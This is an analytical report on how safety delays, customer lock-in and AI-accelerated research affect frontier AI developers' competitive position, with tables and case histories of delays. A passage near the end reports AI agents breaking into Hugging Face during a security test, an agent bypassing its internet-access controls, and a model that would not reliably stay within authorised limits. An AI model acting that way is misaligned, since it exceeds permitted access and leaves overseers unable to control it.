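*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) claims that market power now depends less on who has the best model than on whose products companies build into their work, which it calls the application layer. It argues that developers price low while companies are making their first choices, and that those customers then stay even when a better model appears. The draft compares this with Google's hold on search but considers lock-in far stronger in business software, because integration takes months of engineering.

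The October 2025 draft's argument relies on model capabilities levelling off, but Epoch AI's index of capabilities has kept rising. Business customers have also been less settled than the argument requires, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers six months after the draft. A developer can even lose some of its model customers by selling applications. Sacra, citing *Forbes*, reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

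The claim is more plausible for agent platforms, the software that controls which steps an AI agent runs, what data and tools it may use, and what happens when a step fails. A company that switches platforms has to rebuild those permissions and procedures as well as its prompts.

In an August survey by VentureBeat, 69% of organisations that used OpenAI's agent tools (52 of 75) made them their main platform, compared with 38% of those that used Anthropic's (17 of 45) (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Random error alone could move the first figure by about 10 points and the second by about 14. The 169 respondents also chose to take part, and they leaned towards mid-sized companies outside the technology industry.

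In this series, Microsoft's platform led in spring, Anthropic's in June, Microsoft's again in July and OpenAI's in August. Companies don't rebuild their systems every month, so those changes mostly reflect who answered each time. The survey is better evidence that buyers have not settled on a platform, because 121 respondents named one they might adopt, add or replace within a year. Only 16% chose lock-in as their main worry about letting a model developer run this layer, but 28% chose inflexibility across models and tools, which is closely related.

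### How far ahead must a rival be?

The price pattern used earlier to estimate lost revenue implies that a rival's lead is worth a saving of roughly 5% of a customer's spending if the lead is 24 days, 12% if it is 60 days and 32% if it is 180 days. Dividing the cost of moving by that saving gives how long a switch takes to pay off. The moving costs in the table are assumptions, given as shares of a year's spending.

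| Product | Cost of moving | Rival 24 days ahead | Rival 60 days ahead | Rival 180 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model access | 5% | 1 year | 5 months | 2 months |
| Chat subscription | 10% | 2 years | 10 months | 4 months |
| Agent platform | 50% | 10 years | 4 years | 19 months |

Raw access to a model is the easiest to leave, because a programmer with good tests and a router can change models in days. Chat subscriptions run from month to month, and a subscriber who switches mainly loses habits and stored memory. A company on an agent platform would sensibly ignore a rival's lead that it expects to last less than a year and a half, but it can still try the rival's model on a new project, which has no old system to replace.

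About four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, who are at the less protected end of this range. Some of them run agents on Anthropic's platform, but Sacra describes the company's managed agent service as still in beta.

### Lock-in slows the feedback without weakening it

Suppose that only half of customer spending is open to competition each year because earlier contracts and systems tie up the rest. A developer that falls behind then loses half as many sales in the first year as it would without lock-in. Once it has caught up, it wins back only half of the remaining loss each year. If the market is steady, lock-in doesn't change the total loss, but the loss takes longer to arrive and longer to disappear.

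The table applies this to a developer that gives up 10% of its compute to safety every year, with compute growing fivefold a year and a feedback strength of 0.65.

| Spending open to competition each year | Lag in year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 days | 50 days | 61 days | 68 days | 69 days |
| Half | 24 days | 38 days | 48 days | 61 days | 69 days |
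| A quarter | 24 days | 31 days | 38 days | 49 days | 69 days |

The lag settles at the same length in every row, and the gap still grows without limit only if the feedback strength reaches 1. Lock-in gives a careful developer time that it could use to make its safety work cheaper, though at present it probably gives little. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times that of a year earlier, so most spending is new and the top row fits best. The lower rows will become more realistic as growth slows.

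Under lock-in, a developer loses less business from a safety delay after it has signed its customers than before. If an established supplier holds back a model for six weeks, few companies on its agent platform will rebuild their systems over so short a gap. If a newcomer does the same, it misses the companies that choose a platform in those weeks, and it may wait years before they choose again.

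Switching costs can also protect an established supplier that cuts corners on safety. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a supplier that chooses how much to spend on preventing harm and a business customer that chooses how closely to monitor the product. Monitoring is worth the effort only if the customer can respond to what it finds by leaving or demanding compensation. Switching costs weaken these threats, so the customer monitors less, regulators see less evidence, and the supplier has less reason to prevent harm. The supplier still produces whatever safety documents buyers require, because buyers can see them.

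In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the probability of harm is 60% if the supplier takes no precautions. The supplier's precautions lower it to 37% when the switching cost is high and to 27% when it is low. They chose the numbers for illustration, and their model has one supplier and one round, so it leaves out the sales that a careless supplier might lose to a safer rival. They also find that strong enough independent audits raise precautions to the best level for society, however high the switching cost, because an auditor's findings don't depend on whether the customer can leave.

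## Does using AI models for AI research make a delay compound?

Lock-in delays the loss of customers, but a developer can also fall behind in research. AI developers use their best models to write training code, run experiments and analyse the results. If a careful developer's model is late or weak, its researchers have a worse tool, which may delay the next model too.

The effect of a delay depends on whether the developer's own researchers can use the model. If the developer only delays the release, it loses sales, but its researchers keep using the model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were already speeding up the company's work. If the developer also bars its researchers from using the model, it loses research speed too.

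### When research speeds itself up

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), asked whether this loop could sustain itself if AI systems did all the research and the developer bought no more chips. Only software efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, would then improve. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

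Suppose software efficiency has just doubled. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much effort as the last, and so the same amount of time. If *r* is 2, it takes only 1.41 times as much effort and arrives sooner. If *r* is 0.5, it takes four times as much and arrives later. In general,

*time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)*

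Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson considered a value above 1 plausible, but *r* has to be inferred from past software gains, which people achieved using a growing number of chips.

Compute for experiments is the main bottleneck. A million AI researchers with no spare chips can test very few ideas. If limited experiments mean that research speed rises only with the square root of the number of AI researchers, the threshold for *r* doubles to 2. Better software weakens this bottleneck by reducing the compute that many experiments need, but checking that an idea still works at full scale continues to take a lot of compute. Developers also have to train a new model before they benefit from most discoveries, and that can take months.

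The same limit applies to people who use AI as an assistant. If coding and analysis take 40% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other 60%, doing the coding and analysis ten times faster makes the whole project only about 1.6 times faster.

### What a 14-day wait costs

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule exempts alignment, security and safety work.

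The cost depends on how much better the new model is as a research tool. Let the speed-up be how many times faster research goes with a model than without AI. Then:

*days lost = length of the wait × (1 − old speed-up / new speed-up)*

If the old model speeds research up 1.3 times, researchers using it during a 14-day delay do work that would take 18.2 days without AI. With a new model that speeds research up 1.5 times, they would have done 21 days' worth. Once they can use the new model, they need 1.9 days to make up the missing 2.8 days' worth. If the old model's speed-up is 2 and the new model's is 10, catching up takes 11.2 days.

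| Speed-up, old model to new | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 1.5 | 2 days | 8 days | 12 days |
| 1.5 to 2 | 4 days | 15 days | 23 days |
| 2 to 4 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 2 to 10 | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

These figures are in days of research. The next model is delayed by less, because chips still arrive on schedule. Training models more often raises the total loss somewhat. If the speed-up doubles over a year, the rule sets research back seven days when one model brings the whole gain, and about nine days when four models bring equal parts of it. The loss stays below ten days however many models the gain is split across.

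According to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, Amodei wants Congress to impose the longer waits in the table on every frontier developer. A law that made them all wait equally would leave the gaps between them roughly unchanged. But a developer just below the legal threshold could keep using its best model and catch up.

Seven to ten days a year is a small delay in a race where, according to Amodei, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It is also a small safety measure. In a scathing response, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extreme capabilities. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days at most.

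Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic keeps the rule. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei did not promise any log of which jobs used the new model, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Rivals can see a late release but not what a company's researchers run on its own chips. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of an AI race, such secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain.

A developer that is behind can sometimes buy access to the leader's best model. Its researchers then get most of the same speed-up, so using AI for AI research does little to widen the gap between the firms. Anthropic limited this access when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some requests about advanced AI development would silently go to a less capable model, and that Anthropic became more open about this after complaints.

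Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse: the developer with the top model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. If AI sped up the leader's research by a factor of 1.3 and the others' by 1.5, the others would gain 12 days on the leader every 90 days. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing, but it would probably only slow down, because the leader could continue its research with older models.

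### A fixed lag and a widening gap

Suppose a careful developer falls one month behind its rival and then does everything the rival did, a month later. The capability gap between them stays the same if progress is steady and widens if progress accelerates. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has recently risen 14 points a year. At that pace, a one-month lag is a gap of about 1.2 points, this year and next. If the pace doubles, the gap grows to 2.3 points, and at ten times the pace it is 11.7.

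The next table applies this to research done entirely by AI on a fixed stock of chips. The first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and the careful developer is always one month behind its rival. The last three columns give the rival's advantage in software efficiency when its own efficiency has reached 2, 8 and 16 times the starting level.

| *r* | Time for the fourth doubling | Advantage at 2x | Advantage at 8x | Advantage at 16x |
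|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 months | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 6 months | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 2.1 months | 14% | 30% | 43% |

In this model, a one-off delay stays the same length in days. In practice, compute keeps growing, which helps the follower. A developer that loses two days of research and increases its research effort fivefold over the next year can then make up the loss in less than half a day.

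A permanent cut in research effort is worse. If the careful developer always puts 10% less effort into research than its rival, and AI does all the research on fixed chips, it takes ten months to make the progress its rival makes in nine. It is 36 days behind after one year and 73 after two. This is a growth penalty, whereas the same 10% share of compute produced a constant lag of 24 days under the scaling laws. Some of Anthropic's own measures may have this effect. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post reads Amodei's essay as saying that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety work.

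Faster progress also makes delays more harmful relative to giving up compute for safety. If a developer gives up 10% of its compute, its lag in days shrinks as progress speeds up, and the difference in quality stays about the same. With a fixed delay of 24 days, the difference in quality grows with the pace of progress. On the price pattern used earlier to estimate lost revenue, a 24-day lag reduces revenue by about 5%, or about 10% if the pace of progress doubled.

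### How much AI already speeds up research

Anthropic and OpenAI both measure how much of their research is done by AI. Based on ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

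Having AI models do more of the work does not necessarily mean getting results sooner. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but warns that this overstates the gain. In informal polls, staff using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, considered those answers very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

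A survey report by METR (2026) explains part of the difference. People who use AI take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before, so their speed rises more than the value of their work. Bottlenecks explain more of it. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and didn't speed up the rest, research as a whole would go only twice as fast.

METR also found a roughly twofold speedup when it looked for the effect on the models themselves. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the staff's overall judgment, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified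 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought that other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

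Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

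The estimated size of the acceleration depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like acceleration. The index is also skewed towards tasks with checkable answers. On the other hand, METR thought it might be giving too little weight to signs that some growth rates had risen again recently.

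Readers have to take much of this on trust, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. If he is right, the discoveries are valuable and rivals don't yet have them all, and the research loop widens a gap under those two conditions.

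Other observers are more skeptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Scientific American reports that Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" over self-improvement. Both commented before METR published its assessment. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added results from METR's tests of publicly available models and concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

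The evidence best supports a speed-up of roughly 1.5 to 2 times at one company, Anthropic, in late 2026. Some specialists expected less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). No outside group has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google, so nobody can say whether Anthropic gains more than its rivals from using AI models for AI research.

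### Anthropic's plan to close the loop

Mowshowitz sums up the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", meaning that Claude would come to build its own successors. The company's claim that it would lose to its rivals without doing this is sound if *r* is above 1 and discoveries stay secret. A rival one month behind the first developer to automate its research would then fall further behind in capability every month. If *r* is below 1, or if experiments need more chips than the first developer has, automation brings a burst of progress that fades, and a rival that automates a few months later closes most of the gap. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to tell investors that research compute, its largest expense, is essential to its survival.

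Rivals' chips would still matter if a developer closed the loop. In a scenario that Anthropic published in June 2026, summarised in Ojha's *The Capitalist's Conscience*, AI systems become capable of full self-improvement, and the pace of progress then depends less on human research labour and more on compute. A developer with more chips could run more AI researchers and more experiments, so the reinvestment loop and the research loop would reinforce each other. A developer that gave up a share of its chips for safety would then also be able to run fewer AI researchers.

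### How much does the research loop add to the feedback?

The 14-day arithmetic also gives a rough estimate of the feedback strength. A developer that is 24 days behind does its research all year with a model whose quality lags its rival's by 24 days. If the AI speed-up grows 1.8-fold over the year, the developer loses 24 × (1 − 1/1.8), or about 11 days of research. METR's figures imply a 1.8-fold rise for the past year, if AI caused 80% of a doubling and had contributed little before.

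Only part of that loss reaches the next model. The estimates of software progress used earlier, 3 to 10 times a year beside fivefold compute growth, make software about half of all progress. Some discoveries also leak. So for a round of one year,

*added feedback = (1 − old speed-up / new speed-up) × software's share of progress × share of discoveries that stay private*

The table adds this to a feedback strength of 0.7, near the middle of the earlier range of 0.55 to 0.9 for a developer that depends on its own customers. The lags are for a developer that devotes 10% of its compute to safety every year.

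| Growth in AI speed-up over a year | Feedback if half the discoveries stay private | Long-run lag | Feedback if all stay private | Long-run lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 80 days | 0.70 | 80 days |
| 1.3-fold | 0.76 | 99 days | 0.82 | 129 days |
| 1.8-fold | 0.81 | 126 days | 0.92 | 307 days |
| 4-fold | 0.89 | 212 days | 1.08 | no limit |

The 1.8-fold row with half the discoveries private is a reasonable guess. It adds 0.11, about as much as user data might add, which would push a developer at 0.9 past 1. The long-run lags assume that the speed-up keeps growing at the same rate every year, which one year of data from one company cannot establish.

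How well the leader keeps its secrets matters about as much as how fast the speed-up grows. If a leader keeps its best models for internal use, blocks rivals from using the released ones for AI research and loses few staff, the figure in the third row rises from 126 days towards 307. A careful developer could shorten its lag by hiring people from the leader or renting the leader's models for its own research, without doing less safety work.

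## Does one delayed release cost a developer its position for good?

The long-run lags calculated so far come from a safety cost that recurs every year, whereas a single late release happens once. At a feedback strength of 0.8, close to the estimate that includes the research loop, a six-week delay shrinks to 34 days after one year and 14 days after five. The delay would shrink over time unless the strength were 1 or more.

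A delay could do more harm if the market settled during a short window when most customers make their first choice, and a developer with nothing to sell then could never catch up. For that to happen, many new customers must choose within the same few weeks, and most of them must stay with their choice.

Suppose the careful developer releases its model six weeks late. Every week 100 new customers enter the market, and they would normally split evenly between the two firms. During the delay they all choose the rival, so the careful developer loses 300 customers. If 10% of those still with the rival leave each month, about 85 of the 300 remain after a year, while 5,200 people joined the market over the same year. The result depends heavily on how many leave each month.

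| Share leaving the rival each month | Still there after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 62% | 48% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% | 16% |
| 10% | 28% | 8% | 2% |

Business customers stay longer than this. In the survey cited earlier, 11% of corporate teams changed their model provider within a year, or about 1% a month. But a company can add a second supplier without leaving its first, and about half of Ramp's AI-buying customers pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. Only about 1% of Ramp companies buy AI for the first time each month, so about 1.5% would make their first purchase during a six-week delay.

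The consumer market in the winter of 2022–23 fits the argument much better. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within about two months of its launch.

### What happened to first movers in other industries

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery set out the general theory in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). A pioneer can gain from a lead in technology, from taking scarce assets such as good sites before others arrive, and from customers' switching costs. But followers can copy the pioneer cheaply, wait until it is clear what customers want, and exploit a change in technology that the pioneer is slow to adopt.

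Early statistical studies found an advantage for pioneers, the first firms to enter a market, whose market share averaged around 30%. Most used a database of surviving businesses whose managers reported whether they had been pioneers. The database left out pioneers that had closed, and managers of a successful latecomer could easily describe it as a pioneer.

Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis avoided both problems in *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993). They reconstructed the history of 50 product categories and about 500 brands from reports written at the time. Of the pioneers, 47% had failed. Their average market share was 10%, and they still led in only 11% of the categories. Early leaders, the brands that led while the category was starting to grow, did best. They entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, yet only 8% had failed and their average share was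 28%.

Most of these categories were consumer goods, and the gaps between entrants were years long, so the study can't show what a six-week delay does. It does suggest that being late to invent a product matters less than being late when demand takes off. Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built on a language model, to Americans in August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but few people remember it. OpenAI was an early leader in Golder and Tellis's sense, and the developers that held back their chatbots in 2022 missed the start of the growth.

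### The chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

Google's engineers built a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and announced a stronger one, LaMDA, in 2021. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that managers had refused to release the engineers' work to the public because it fell short of the company's safety and fairness standards. Two of the main researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 to found the start-up Character.AI. CNBC reported that after ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, executives told staff that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a small company's.

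Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT launched. It has not won back the lead among consumers. In October 2025 Google reported 650 million monthly users for Bard's successor, Gemini, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Google has recovered in model quality, as Jefferies placed Gemini Neon in the top tier in November 2026. In 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer and De Freitas. Few developers could have afforded this recovery, which Google funded with advertising revenue and supported through its phones and browser.

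Anthropic also had a chatbot ready in 2022. In a 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company held back the first Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was and did not want to start a race. He thought Anthropic arguably had the chance to "seize the ChatGPT moment" and that waiting had real commercial consequences.

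Claude came out in March 2023 and has never had an audience close to ChatGPT's, but Anthropic passed OpenAI among Ramp's business customers in April 2026. The delay may well have lost Anthropic the consumer market, though nobody can know, because a small company with few chips might have struggled to serve a hundred million people anyway. Amodei also told the story as proof of Anthropic's principles, which gave him a reason to emphasize how much the delay hurt the company.

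OpenAI itself was holding back a better model when it launched ChatGPT. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and did not release it until 14 March 2023, after what it described as six months of work to make the model safer and better aligned. The delay did no visible damage to OpenAI's position. ChatGPT was winning customers with an older model in the meantime, and GPT-4 still had a clear technical lead in September 2023.

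### Delays from 2024 to 2026

Developers miss release dates for many reasons besides safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reported in November 2024 that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, no longer promised Opus 3.5 that year and had not cited safety as the reason. Anthropic never released a model under that name, and its largest model had no successor until May 2025. The company's revenue still grew rapidly, mostly from a smaller model.

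A short safety delay followed in February 2025, after Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, a decision he called painful, while he was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the tests took almost a week and showed that the model was less dangerous than the staff had feared. The funding round closed, and the model became the most used of the three releases that Fradkin studied on OpenRouter.

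The wait was far longer for Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduces on his blog thezvi, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only selected partners could use them, to repair their own systems. Amodei thought Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

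Anthropic's position didn't visibly suffer during those months. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, and it overtook OpenAI on Ramp's index. It was also short of chips, so an earlier release would have brought in less extra revenue than demand for the model suggests. The delay may have hurt Anthropic later, when OpenAI gained ground with its Astra model in the third quarter. Anthropic would have had more room for a bad quarter if it had still held its full lead. Mowshowitz attributes that quarter to Anthropic's own models and the strength of Astra, and does not list the delay as a cause.

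Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by switching off its two newest models, including Fable 5, for everyone. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. It lifted the restrictions at the end of June, as the Greek news site Newsbeast reports from Politico, so the interruption lasted less than a month. Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in the following quarter, though it had more than doubled in the quarter before.

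OpenAI's pauses began after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had paused pre-release reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in training bypassed the controls on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

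OpenAI's position improved over the same months. Daily use of its Codex tool rose tenfold from early August, and the share of Ramp's customers that pay OpenAI held at 40.6% in October. OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only on 3 September, so few customers needed its successor yet. The pauses could still hurt OpenAI later, when the delayed models would have been on sale.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

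Anthropic delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month, according to its October prospectus. It did so to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The prospectus also warned investors that such precautions might make Anthropic's models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reports.

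Amodei gave a wider reason on 30 November, when he announced that pretraining would start in January instead of November. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and Ortutay reports that he would extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress by January. Anthropic is using the time to build restricted computing clusters and improve the model's alignment. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the delays costly.

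Outsiders cannot confirm much of this because, as Tech Trenches points out, they never saw the original date and will not see training begin. The blog still argues that the schedule did change in some way, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers had new models to buy while the training run was delayed.

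It is too early to see any effect on sales, and investors did not react as if they expected a large one. If the full six-week delay reached customers, the price pattern used earlier implies a loss of about 8% of revenue, or $1.4 billion a quarter at the third-quarter rate, for as long as the lag lasted. The actual loss is probably lower, because Anthropic can keep improving its current models with reinforcement learning, and the chips it books for later months will arrive on schedule.

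### Delays by choice and delays by order

Developers choose when to delay, which makes these cases look less damaging than delays in general. OpenAI waited months to release GPT-4 when it had no close rival and already had a popular product on sale. Anthropic held back Mythos when it believed it was months ahead. A developer level with its rivals, or behind them, would have had more to lose by waiting, so few such cases exist. The closest are the first Claude and Google's chatbots, because neither Anthropic nor Google had a competing product on sale when demand took off. Those delays also seem to have done the most damage.

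A forced interruption would be better evidence than a voluntary delay, since the developer can't choose when it happens. The suspension of Fable 5 is the only clear example, but it was short and came just before a quarter in which several other things went wrong. Government orders to suspend a model are probably more harmful per day than voluntary delays. A developer that holds back a new model leaves its customers with the old one, but Anthropic's customers lost a product they had begun to use, and some had to find another supplier within hours.

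OpenAI's pauses fall between the two. No regulator ordered them, but OpenAI had little choice after its agents attacked another company. Such pauses also come without warning, so they are hard for rivals to match. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

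### What a delay costs in a race for one prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts a number on the advantage of arriving first. In this model, three developers race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the race takes 18 months. One developer then wins a commercial prize, which makes up half of everything the three firms stand to gain. Each month of head start improves a developer's odds against a rival:

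*odds = e^(0.075 × months ahead)*

A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three arrive together. The table shows the reverse case, in which a developer arrives late. The losses in the table include the cost of receiving the money later, at Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month, but leave out any benefit from greater safety.

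| Days late at the finish | Chance of the prize if late alone | Loss of expected value if late alone | Loss if all three are equally late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 32.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 42 | 31.1% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| 126 | 26.8% | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| 365 | 16.9% | 26.9% | 3.0% |

A six-week delay therefore lowers a developer's chance of winning by about two percentage points, even in a model built around a race. An early delay also shrinks before the finish. Gan assumes that a developer's compute keeps growing while it pauses, so it resumes with more chips than it had when it stopped. A six-week pause at the start delays its finish by only about 15 days, while the same pause just before the end delays it by nearly the full six weeks.

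Gan calculated the figure of 0.075 rather than measuring it. The calculation assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, and works out how large the reward for speed must be to make that their best choice. It also assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25%, developers need less reward to race as hard, and the figure falls to about 0.01. A year's lead would then multiply the odds by only about 1.1, and a delay of weeks would hardly matter. The model also leaves out revenue earned along the way, so it omits the feedback by which an early loss of customers could slow a developer down.

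### Why a shared wait costs less

If all three developers arrive equally late, nobody's chance of the prize changes. They lose only the interest on the delay, so in the table a shared delay costs a developer about a tenth as much as a lone one. A shared delay also removes more danger, because in Gan's model a catastrophe at any one developer destroys the gains of all three.

If all three developers slow down enough to arrive a year later, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%. This roughly doubles each developer's chance of surviving to collect its gains, and so its expected value. If only one slows down that much while the others race, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 68%, and the careful developer is about 6% worse off than if it had raced. Each developer would therefore welcome a rule that bound all three, but would not slow down that much alone.

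Gan finds that when one developer holds back, its rivals hold back only a little. If one developer almost stops, the others cut the share of their compute that goes to research only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the safety gain that a common rule would bring. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model each developer still gains as much by racing as it did before the accord.

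Amodei's proposed law would directly limit the speed of AI development, but only at frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During the wait, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to build the next frontier models, except for safety work. The developer could still sell the new model to customers unless regulators also blocked its release.

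*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of rapid AI progress. A 60-day wait after each new model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days in total. The 14-day version, which Anthropic has adopted on its own, delayed it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If we combine this result with Gan's figures, a developer following the 60-day rule would lose about 11% of its expected value if it acted alone, but only about 1% if its two rivals followed the rule too.

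A common rule has to cover everyone who could take the lead, and developers have to be able to check that the others are following it. A rival that secretly used its new model during the wait would gain a head start on everyone who obeyed. Outside experts with employee-like access, known as embedded evaluators, could make cheating harder, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company.

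An American law would not apply to Chinese developers. According to Amodei, US models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might slow down, because some of them learn from the output of American models, and the newest American models would also arrive later.

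## Can a reputation for reliability compound in favour of careful developers?

The other feedback loops increase a safety cost or, at best, leave it unchanged. Reputation could reduce it if customers learn that a careful developer's models fail less often and spend more on them as a result.

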